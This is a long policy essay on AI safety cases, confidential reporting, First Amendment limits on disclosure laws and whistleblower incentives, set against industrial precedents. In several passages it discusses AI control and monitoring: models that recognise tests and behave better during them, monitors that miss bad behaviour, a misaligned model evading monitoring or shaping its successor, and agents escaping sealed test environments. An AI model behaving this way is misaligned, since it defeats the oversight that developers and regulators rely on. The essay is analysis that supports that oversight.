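At first, developers mainly argued that their models were safe because tests found few dangerous skills. That argument is now much less useful for the most capable models. OpenAI put its Astra model in its highest category for cyber risk, so a safety case for Astra would have to rest mostly on safeguards and on how the model behaves.

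Later in 2024, Buhl and colleagues explained how a safety case could fit with the safety frameworks that developers were beginning to publish. A framework applies to a whole company, while a safety case covers one system. The developer also has to justify the framework itself. For example, if it releases every model that scores below 50 percent on a test of biological skills, it must explain why 50 percent is low enough. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set such thresholds, but not to show that models below them are safe enough.

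Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an imaginary model with a trillion parameters, available to anyone with a free account. They defined unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million a year that the model causes an event with 1,000 deaths or more. The developer leaves margins for a year of improvements in how people use the model and for some further training, and must write a new case once the model passes those margins. They offered the sketch as an illustration and did not claim that such a case would be sound.

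The arithmetic shows how demanding that limit is. If nothing has gone wrong in N years of independent experience, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that the annual rate is below about 3/N. Reaching 1 in 10 million from experience alone would therefore take about 30 million years. The developer has to rely on an argument about what the model can do, and small doubts about that argument soon outweigh the limit. Suppose the developer is 99 percent sure that its tests would have revealed a dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing such an event. The remaining risk is

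0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the limit.

### Criticism from safety engineers

Professional safety-case engineers have found the AI versions lacking in substance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper from the University of York, argues that AI researchers have borrowed the name and the general idea but left out much of the method. Most AI proposals deal with the decision to release a finished model, whereas engineers in aviation, nuclear power and defence begin the safety case during design and keep revising it until the system is retired.

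Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines. Airlines can trust an engine because its manufacturer made thousands of careful decisions to reduce the chance of harm, and bird-strike testing is one step among many. An AI developer that points to a finished model's good test results has done only the testing step. A fuller case would also cover choices made before and during training, such as whether to remove material on dangerous pathogens from the training data. In one AI template, the York team found the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" attached directly to test evidence, with no argument connecting the two. They warn that such work could end up as "paper safety", the problem Haddon-Cave found with the Nimrod.

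AI developers have a reasonable excuse for some of this. An engineer designs each part of an engine and can usually explain what it does, but a model's abilities come from training, not from individual design, and developers often discover them only through tests. This limits what a design argument can show. Developers should still record what they put into the model and why, and those early decisions may deserve more scrutiny than usual because the product is so unpredictable.

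Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have worked on safety-critical systems such as aircraft controls for decades. In their 2025 paper *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, they expressed concern that AI developers were drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly, saying too little about which risks are tolerable, and using methods without a theory of why a model behaves as it does. They also warned that techniques good enough for everyday software do not scale up to critical systems, which require orders of magnitude more confidence.

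The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows why it matters what a safety case covers. A safety case for OpenAI's models alone would have missed the flaw in other software that let the company's agents reach the internet. If it had also covered the surrounding network, it would have had to include the claim that the agents could not reach the internet, and a reviewer could have asked what evidence supported that. Anthropic had relied on the same claim in its own tests, where it was also false.

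The reasonably-practicable test also gives unstable results when nobody knows the probabilities. Suppose a developer could delay a model for more safety work, at a cost of £100 million, to reduce the risk of a disaster that would kill 10,000 people. If the work cuts the chance of the disaster by 1 in 1,000, it saves ten expected lives, worth £20 million. With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must do the work if it costs up to £200 million, so it must delay. If the work cuts the chance by only 1 in 100,000, the limit falls to £2 million and the developer may go ahead. Offshore engineers can use decades of records of leaks and fires to choose between such estimates, but AI developers mostly can't.

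Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes a more basic objection, which Feakins and colleagues discuss. He thinks that writing safety cases would make developers reason worse, and he would rather they concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. The York team replies that the purpose of a proper safety case is to collect such evidence throughout development. Both sides would object to a company that decides to release a model and then asks its staff to justify the decision.

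### The European model report

The closest legal equivalent to a safety case for AI is the model report that developers send to the AI Office under the EU's Code of Practice. The report must justify the remaining risks in detail, include safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer must also explain how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. These requirements cover most of a safety case, and the one about conditions is close to a requirement to identify defeaters, the reasons a safety argument might fail.

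The report differs from an offshore safety case in two ways. The Code has no equivalent of HSE's limit of 1 in 1,000 or the gross-disproportion test, so each developer proposes its own standard for acceptable risk. The developer also doesn't need the AI Office to accept the report before selling the model. The Office can ask questions, run its own evaluations, and eventually order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but until it issues such an order, a developer with a poor argument can keep selling.

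The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally, where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. The York team's complaint about timing applies here too, since a developer can face serious risks long before it releases a model or uses it internally.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

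After the July attack, OpenAI moved to address the training process itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star" and said it was still writing a framework. By the time it published *Managing frontier AI risk* in November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases as part of its controls.

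The September guidelines address confirmation bias fairly directly. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, a colleague from outside the group that wrote the case writes a dissent report, looking for gaps in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team must answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then examine the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause all training that depends on the case.

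OpenAI also reviews a model and its safeguards before moving it from research to staff use, and again before public release. An internal safety advisory group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). With the dissent reports, this process is more demanding than SB 53 or the EU Code requires. But everyone who can veto these decisions works for OpenAI or sits on its board, and a veto from an executive whose company loses money by waiting is weaker than one from a regulator.

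| Arrangement | Who must be satisfied beforehand | What a regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| British offshore safety case | HSE and the Secretary of State | Refuse acceptance, which makes operation illegal |
| EU model report | The developer's own decision-makers | Investigate, then order restrictions or withdrawal |
| California SB 53 | The developer's own decision-makers | Sue over broken promises or misleading statements |
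| OpenAI's training safety cases | OpenAI's senior reviewers | No regulator has to review the case |

Under the guidelines, auditors should get enough access to check whether a safety case is valid. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first organisations to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The assessors can criticise an argument but have no power to reject it.

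### Public examples and missing evidence

Most public AI safety cases are sketches or templates. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked on examples arguing that a model is safe enough because it cannot carry out serious cyberattacks, or because measures are in place to control it even if it cannot be trusted. Google DeepMind researchers published tests in 2025 that could support a case that a model is incapable of scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims. These examples help developers learn how to build an argument, but nobody had to approve one before a developer released a model.

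Anthropic went further in October 2025 with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. The company argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that its deployed models would take misaligned actions that later contributed to a catastrophe. METR published a review in which it agreed with the overall conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument. This is much closer to a real safety case, because outsiders can read the reasoning and see where a critic found it weak. However, the main model covered, Claude Opus 4, had been on sale for five months, so METR was judging a decision that Anthropic had already made.

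Readers of such a document still lack several things that HSE's assessors had. They can't inspect the model's training records or the network around it, and they have no agreed test for whether failing to find a dangerous ability means the model lacks it. Control arguments depend on how often monitoring misses bad behaviour, which is hard to measure because a miss leaves no alert. Trustworthiness arguments are weaker still if a model can recognise a test and behave better during it.

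AI developers could at least find out faster than oil companies whether their safety arguments are reliable. A platform operator may wait decades for a fire that tests its refuge, while an AI developer runs agents in supposedly sealed environments every day. If each safety case contained specific claims, such as "no agent will reach the internet during this test", auditors could record how many turned out to be false. Suppose developers were 99 percent sure of each of 200 such claims. They would expect about two to be false. If ten were, regulators would have good reason to distrust the developers' other 99 percent claims, including those about disasters that have never happened.

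## What is published and what only the regulator sees

British officials read every offshore safety case, but the public sees almost none of them. AI developers also now send some reports only to governments. Officials usually justify this secrecy by arguing that publication would help attackers, cause panic or reveal trade secrets. American regulators have decades of experience with each argument. Companies can also challenge disclosure laws in American courts on free speech grounds, and several have recently won.

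### Worst-case accidents at chemical plants

Under a 1990 law, American plants that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals must work out what would happen if their largest tank failed. For a toxic gas, the plant assumes that the tank's entire contents escape within ten minutes, in weather that disperses the gas slowly. It then reports how far the gas could travel at harmful concentrations and how many people live within that distance. For a rail car holding 90 tons of chlorine in a city, the distance is roughly 14 miles. A circle of that radius covers about 616 square miles. With 1,000 residents per square mile, the plant would report about 616,000 people at risk, although the wind would carry the gas over only part of the circle.

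About 15,000 plants filed their first plans around the June 1999 deadline. The EPA had planned to publish the plans in full online, as it had done with the Toxics Release Inventory. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a terrorist could use a national database to rank plants by the number of people a release could reach. The EPA agreed to keep the scenarios off its website, but anyone could still request the database under the Freedom of Information Act and post it. In August 1999 Congress blocked such requests for a year and ordered a study. The Justice Department concluded that online publication would make an attack more likely, while the EPA concluded that it would lead plants to reduce their hazards.

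The compromise, adopted in August 2000, provided for at least 50 federal reading rooms. A visitor with photo identification can read the scenarios for ten plants a month from anywhere in the country, plus those for plants near home or work. Visitors can take notes but not make copies. The rule lets residents learn about nearby plants but makes it hard to compile a list of targets, since one person reading about ten plants a month would need 125 years to cover 15,000. It also makes it hard for journalists to rank plants by danger, the kind of comparison that had embarrassed companies in the Toxics Release Inventory.

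Much of the danger from chemical plant scenarios came from collecting them in one place, but a single document about an AI model can be dangerous because one working method of defeating the model's safeguards may be all an attacker needs. A developer can still publish how often such attacks succeeded and give the successful prompts only to officials.

### Bank ratings and the 2009 stress test

American bank examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market movements, and give it an overall rating. Banks are not allowed to reveal these ratings, because a bad one could start a run. Suppose a bank has $100 million in loans and owes depositors $90 million. It can repay everyone if it waits for borrowers to pay. If all the depositors want their money at once, the bank has to sell its loans quickly, perhaps for $80 million,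 and without deposit insurance the last depositors to withdraw lose $10 million. Each depositor therefore has a reason to withdraw as soon as others might, even if the bank is sound.

By early 2009 investors distrusted nearly every large American bank, and secrecy about the banks' condition no longer reassured them. The Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how much each of the 19 largest would lose in a deeper recession and published the results bank by bank that May. They projected total losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten banks to raise a combined $75 billion in capital. The Treasury had promised to supply the money if private investors wouldn't, and nearly all of the ten raised the capital without it.

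Donald Morgan, Stavros Peristiani and Vanessa Savino later studied how share prices responded. Investors had already worked out which banks would fall short, but not by how much, and they marked down the shares of banks whose shortfalls were larger than expected. So publication gave the market new information. It's harder to say how much publication helped end the panic, because the Treasury's promise came with it.

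A European test the following year suggests that publication alone is not enough. Regulators examined 91 banks in July 2010 and found only seven short of capital, by a total of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but by the end of November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

Preventing panic seems a weak reason to withhold information about frontier AI, because a dangerous model does not become more dangerous when people stop using it, whereas a bank becomes less safe when customers leave. However, a short delay in publication makes sense for a security flaw that developers haven't fixed yet.

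### Trade secrets in public-records law

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. For decades, when companies had been required to submit commercial information, most courts exempted it only if its release was likely to cause them substantial competitive harm.

The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked how much each shop in the country received from the federal food-stamp programme. A trial judge ordered the government to release the figures. The government did not appeal, but a grocers' trade group did, and won. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. Three justices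 would have kept a requirement to show some genuine harm.

A developer that never publishes its training compute and gives the figure to a federal agency in confidence would probably meet this test without showing that a rival could use it. A 2016 amendment still requires agencies to foresee some harm before they withhold a record, but judges disagree about how much more this requires when the record contains business information.

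In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court said the government might owe a company compensation for revealing trade secrets it had promised by law to protect, but not for revealing data the company submitted after the law stated that officials might release it. Legislators who may want to publish AI reports later should therefore say so before companies begin filing them.

### When the constitution protects silence

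The First Amendment limits laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that the outcome of a case usually depends on which of three tests the judge applies.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial statements about a product or service | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
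| *Central Hudson* | Other commercial speech | The duty directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The duty is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest; few laws pass |

The most lenient test comes from a 1985 case about Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this, reasoning that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding factual information about its own terms.

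Courts disagree about how far this reasoning extends. On orders from Congress, the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2012 required companies to investigate whether their products contained minerals from mines that might fund armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some companies had to state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court struck down the requirement to make that statement in 2014 and again in 2015, but left in place the duties to investigate and file a report. The majority thought the statement made a company confess to moral responsibility for a war.

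The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, decided a case closer to AI law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to post their terms of service and report twice a year on how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. A lower court had upheld the reporting requirement under *Zauderer*, according to the legal research site Midpage, but the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked it. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the court suggested a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies, but this law made them take positions on politically charged subjects.

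### The climate ruling and xAI's lawsuit

On 9 November 2026 the same appeals court ruled on two Californian climate laws. One would require a bakery chain, for example, to report the emissions from its ovens and the electricity it buys and, from 2027, those of the farms that grow its wheat. The other required a report on how climate change might affect the company's finances.

The court allowed the first two kinds of emissions report under the intermediate test but found that the other duties probably violate the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that a company's figures for its suppliers would rely on other firms' data or on rough estimates. The risk-report requirement failed because it made companies give predictions and value judgments on a politically contested subject. The Dispute Index's *California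 SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that the ruling is preliminary and that either side can ask a larger group of judges to rehear it.

The court is also considering xAI's December 2025 challenge to AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train AI systems available to Californians. The summary covers twelve topics, including who owns the data, when the developer collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. In its complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI says training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public".

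Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law in March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the decision. Bernal considered the required summaries of training data commercial speech, because a customer choosing a model for medical questions might reasonably want to know whether its developer trained it on medical data. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test, which is stricter than the *Zauderer* test, and said xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" that it would win after both sides presented more evidence.

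xAI's appeal came before the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had published no decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. AB 2013 remains in force meanwhile. Supporters of the law, including the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026), compare the summaries to ingredient labels. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could undo other transparency laws as well.

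### Which AI duties could survive a challenge

| Duty | Argument for upholding it | Argument against |
|---|---|---|
| Release dates, languages, intended uses | Plain facts about a product | Hardly any |
| Reports of past incidents | Facts that officials need in an emergency | One category requires a judgment about catastrophic risk |
| Training-data summaries | Facts that help customers compare models | Customers may not need this much detail |
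| Safety frameworks | The company describes its own policies | The state chose the topics |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | The company reports its own tests of its own product | They involve predictions about a contested subject |

The risk summaries in SB 53 look the most vulnerable to legal challenge. They resemble the climate-risk reports, and in 2024 the Ninth Circuit also blocked a law that made online companies assess the risks their services posed to children. Companies would have given those assessments to the Attorney General in confidence, so confidentiality may not protect SB 53's summaries on internal use.

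California has good replies to a claim that SB 53 unconstitutionally compels speech. A climate-risk report had to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation, whereas a developer can report that its model completed 12 of 40 hacking tasks. The law on children's online services asked companies to judge which content was harmful, which came close to regulating other people's speech. A state also has a stronger interest in preventing mass deaths than in informing investors. I think a duty to publish test results would probably survive, but a duty to explain how likely a catastrophe is might not. SB 53 also has a clause intended to preserve the rest of the law if a court strikes down one duty.

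American courts may be most reluctant to let a state compel the kind of explanation that a safety case provides, so requiring specific facts is legally safer. Specific facts are also easier for outsiders to compare and for auditors to check, but they may not be enough to judge how dangerous a model is.

### Who sees what under AI law

| Information | Who can read it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
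| Californian frameworks and transparency reports | Everyone | The document, minus any redactions |
| Californian summaries of risk from internal use | Emergency-services staff who need to know | Nothing |
| Californian incident reports | The same office, which may pass them to other authorities | Anonymized, combined information once a year from 2027 |
| Full European model reports | The EU's AI Office | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
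| The federal test for advanced hacking ability | Officials with access to classified information | The fact that the test exists |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must keep the full version for five years but doesn't have to send it to the state. If a framework reads "we will delay release if the model scores above [redacted]", no official will routinely check whether the missing number is 20 or 95, or whether it was really a trade secret.

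The legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests on the grounds that releasing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details of an unpatched flaw for a few weeks, but the exemption has no end date and covers the whole document. The yearly report on incidents may not reveal much either, because there are only a handful of large developers and officials might have to leave out nearly every detail to keep a company anonymous.

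The federal test is even more secret. A June 2026 executive order created a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking abilities, and a classified benchmark determines which models qualify. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that publishing detailed tests could help attackers evaluate and improve their own systems. But if officials decided to review any model that solves 30 of 40 tasks, then reviewed one that solved 28 and overlooked one that solved 33, outsiders would have no way to find out. In August, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain publicly how it classifies models and whether developers can appeal, with a classified annex for anything too sensitive to publish.

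### Models used inside the company

Developers increasingly use their best models to write code, generate training data and test other models, sometimes before anyone outside has access. SB 53 requires summaries of the resulting catastrophic risks but doesn't specify what facts they should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list covering these models' abilities, uses, safeguards and governance. They include any model that does work with a material effect on the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use the same model. If companies can't answer everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four questions:

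- What worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and what will it do if it sees some?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to them?
- What share of changes to the system that trains frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is the most promising, because part of the answer is a number that an auditor could check against the company's records. If a developer makes 10,000 such changes a month and experts review 90 percent, the other 1,000 get no expert review, and a model could have made some of them to influence its successor. A percentage would also be easier to defend in court than an opinion about risk.

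Every answer a developer gives carries some risk. Details of monitoring could help attackers, and perhaps a misaligned model, evade it. If a developer revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might learn its strategy and hurry to do the same. Frank answers could also embarrass the developer, which might then investigate itself less thoroughly.

Charnock and colleagues would address most of this by having developers publish a general account and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators such as METR. They want a new report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change. Some developers have already allowed this kind of access. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later let METR test their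 most capable internal models.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify such reports, but they think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later expose them. That seems optimistic, since California's fines are small for companies of this size and a false claim about an internal model may never be discovered. Confidential reports would be more reliable if evaluators had access to the systems described, as METR did, and could tell the regulator what they found.

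### Checking the regulator

When only officials see a report, the public can't tell whether they read it, understood it or acted on it. Silicon Valley Bank is a recent example. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The Federal Reserve later published its confidential files on the bank, which showed that supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as for similar banks. They had known about serious weaknesses but hadn't made managers fix them quickly enough. Secrecy kept outsiders from asking why the supervisors were so slow, and it didn't prevent a run, though publishing the findings earlier might have caused one sooner.

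*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended pairing public information with independent checks of companies' safety claims. Those checks matter most for information the public cannot see, but SB 53 does not require them for the internal-use summaries, which only the regulator sees.

Regulators can disclose a good deal about their own work without revealing companies' secrets. Britain's HSE, for example, published counts of the problems it had raised and settled in offshore safety cases. California's emergency-services office could publish how many internal-use summaries it received, how many follow-up questions it asked and how often a developer changed something as a result. It could also release older summaries once the models were out of use, after removing details of any safeguards that newer models still rely on. SB 53 doesn't require either.

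## Concealment, penalties and whistleblowers

A company with bad news to report may hide it. Cruise left the worst fact about its 2023 robotaxi crash out of its reports, and officials learned of it within weeks. Boeing, Volkswagen and the American cigarette companies hid far more for years or decades, and no regulator caught any of them by reading their filings.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, has flight-control software called MCAS that pushes the nose down when a sensor indicates it is too high. Boeing designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to lower speeds, including those shortly after take-off. In November 2016, two of Boeing's technical pilots realised how far Boeing had extended it. They didn't tell the group at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that decides how much training pilots need for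 a new model. According to the Justice Department, Boeing fraudulently obtained a training decision based on "incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS". The FAA group required only a short computer-based course and left MCAS out of its report, so most pilots had never heard of the software.

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid simulator training, which is expensive for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required the training.

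In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off the MCAS software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the pilots couldn't regain control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight the following March (Fortune, 2025). The two crashes killed 346 people. The FAA's training group learned what MCAS could do only after the first crash.

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets selected Boeing employees do certification work on its behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX. After an 18-month investigation, a House committee concluded that the arrangement had compromised the FAA's oversight and that Boeing had a "culture of concealment", according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.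 In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault and judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency.

The FAA also failed to share information internally. Boeing had told the FAA engineers who approved the plane's design about the wider use of MCAS, but the FAA's training group worked separately and didn't find out. California could have the same problem, because its emergency-services office receives incident reports while the Attorney General enforces the law. Frontier developers also have more freedom than Boeing did, because they run most of their own safety tests and no regulator appoints or supervises the staff who run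 them.

In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. NewsNation's *Boeing agrees to $2.5B settlement to resolve US criminal probe* breaks this down into $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for victims' families and $243.6 million as a criminal penalty. The penalty equalled what prosecutors calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. A fine equal to the gain deters a company only if it is certain to be caught. Boeing lost far more, around $20 billion, because regulators grounded the plane for 20 months.

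Boeing said the agreement was based on the conduct of two former employees, Inside Defense reported. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022. Prosecutors later accused Boeing of breaking the agreement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The Justice Department then settled the case in exchange for further payments, and the judge dismissed the charge in November 2025.

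### Volkswagen's diesel cars

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, only during emissions tests. Laboratories test a car on rollers, running it through a fixed sequence of speeds without turning the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software switched on the full pollution controls when it detected these conditions and reduced them on the road.

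The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, uncovered this while looking for evidence that diesels sold in America were cleaner than those in Europe. It paid engineers at West Virginia University less than $100,000 to drive three cars on ordinary roads in 2013 with measuring equipment in the back. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it.

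Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled about 500,000 cars for a software update. California's air regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still broke the emissions limit. The regulator and the EPA then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels unless it explained the results. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee ignored instructions from superiors and told Californian officials that the cars behaved differently during tests. The company formally admitted this two weeks later. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software that changed their behavior during tests.

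Without the road tests, regulators would have had no reason to question Volkswagen. Even then, the company deflected their questions for more than a year and answered truthfully only when it couldn't sell its new models. An AI model that recognises tests can produce the same gap between test results and real behaviour without any engineer intending it. Outsiders can look for that gap in a model on public sale, as the West Virginia engineers did with cars, but not in one that a developer uses only internally.

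### What cigarette companies knew

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* uses tobacco as a precedent for companies holding private evidence of harm. By the mid-1950s, several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and an American Cancer Society study had found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. The companies' own research confirmed the danger, but they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first federal rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on each packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The companies had lobbied against stronger warnings, including a skull and crossbones that a South Dakota bill would have required.

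Unlike Boeing and Volkswagen, the cigarette companies had almost no legal duty to disclose their research, so most of it stayed secret for about 40 years. In 1994 newspapers and a professor in California received thousands of pages that a paralegal had copied at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. A lawsuit by the state of Minnesota then forced the industry to hand over millions more. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

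The California report says it does not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives, and it notes that many have published safety frameworks. But the tobacco case shows how a company might avoid a badly drafted disclosure duty. Philip Morris had some of its most sensitive research done at a laboratory it bought in Germany. A law that covered only tests a developer ran itself would similarly miss tests it commissioned from a contractor.

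### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. In each case, shareholders sued and the suit was neither dismissed as weak nor settled for a trivial sum. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first brought the fraud to light, which was often not the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the executive known for warning Enron's chairman.

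| Who brought the fraud to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Financial analysts | 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Employees and industry regulators did well at finding fraud partly because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, whereas the SEC has to search for it. After a 2002 auditing standard gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, their share of detected frauds rose from 6 to 24 percent.

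The study covers only frauds that somebody found, so it can't show who misses the most fraud. Those frauds were also financial, which gives investors and analysts a reason to look for them. Fewer people have a financial reason to check whether an AI developer skipped a biological-weapons test, so employees would probably matter more in exposing that.

In 45 percent of the cases where an employee blew the whistle, the employee stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82 percent said that the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress gave employees in 2002 led more of them to come forward.

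### Paying people to report

Rewards seem to work better than protection alone. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Such rewards are most likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the health-care frauds in the study, compared with 14 percent of the others. Successful claimants in the sample received an average of $46.7 million.

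Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so later researchers looked for comparisons with fewer other differences. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) used appeals court rulings that made False Claims Act rewards easier or harder to win in particular regions. Where rewards became easier to win, employees filed more cases, and a larger share of the cases led to settlements. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) estimated that the SEC's reward programme reduced accounting fraud by 12 to 22 percent at companies whose employees had not previously been eligible for rewards under state laws.

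Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in 2010. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), a whistleblower must come forward voluntarily, before the agency asks, with original information that leads to a successful case and penalties above $1 million. The reward is 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects, so if it collected $50 million, the whistleblower would receive $5 million to $15 million. The SEC pays less to people who delayed without good reason or took part in the wrongdoing.

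| Fiscal year | People rewarded | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 47 | $255m |
| 2025 | 48 | $60m |
| 2026 | 65 | $158m |

The SEC had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by the end of fiscal 2024, and the total since 2011 has reached about $2.4 billion. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026), the source of the 2026 figures, nevertheless suggests that the agency has become less generous.

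Rewards also attract useless reports. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. The agency can permanently bar anyone who files three frivolous claims for a reward. An AI regulator would hear from far fewer employees, but it would need experts who could tell a serious warning from a mistaken one.

Employees of AI companies can already use the SEC programme if their employer has misled investors. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the agency that the company's agreements made staff give up their right to such rewards. But the programme doesn't cover a danger to the public that a company has described accurately to investors.

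### When silence pays for an AI developer

A tax evader who gets caught has to pay the tax as well as a penalty. A developer that hides a bad test result to avoid delaying a model would pay SB 53's fine, but the fine doesn't take back what it earned by releasing early. If the developer cares only about money and faces no other cost, silence pays when

value of avoiding the delay > chance of detection × penalty

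Suppose a developer has revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, and each day of delay costs it 5 percent of daily revenue, or $5 million. The table shows the longest delay the developer would accept to avoid the maximum penalty. The European figures use the maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover, about $1.1 billion for this company.

| Chance of detection | California, one violation: expected penalty | Longest delay it would accept | EU: expected penalty | Longest delay it would accept |
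|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | 29 minutes | $110m | 22 days |
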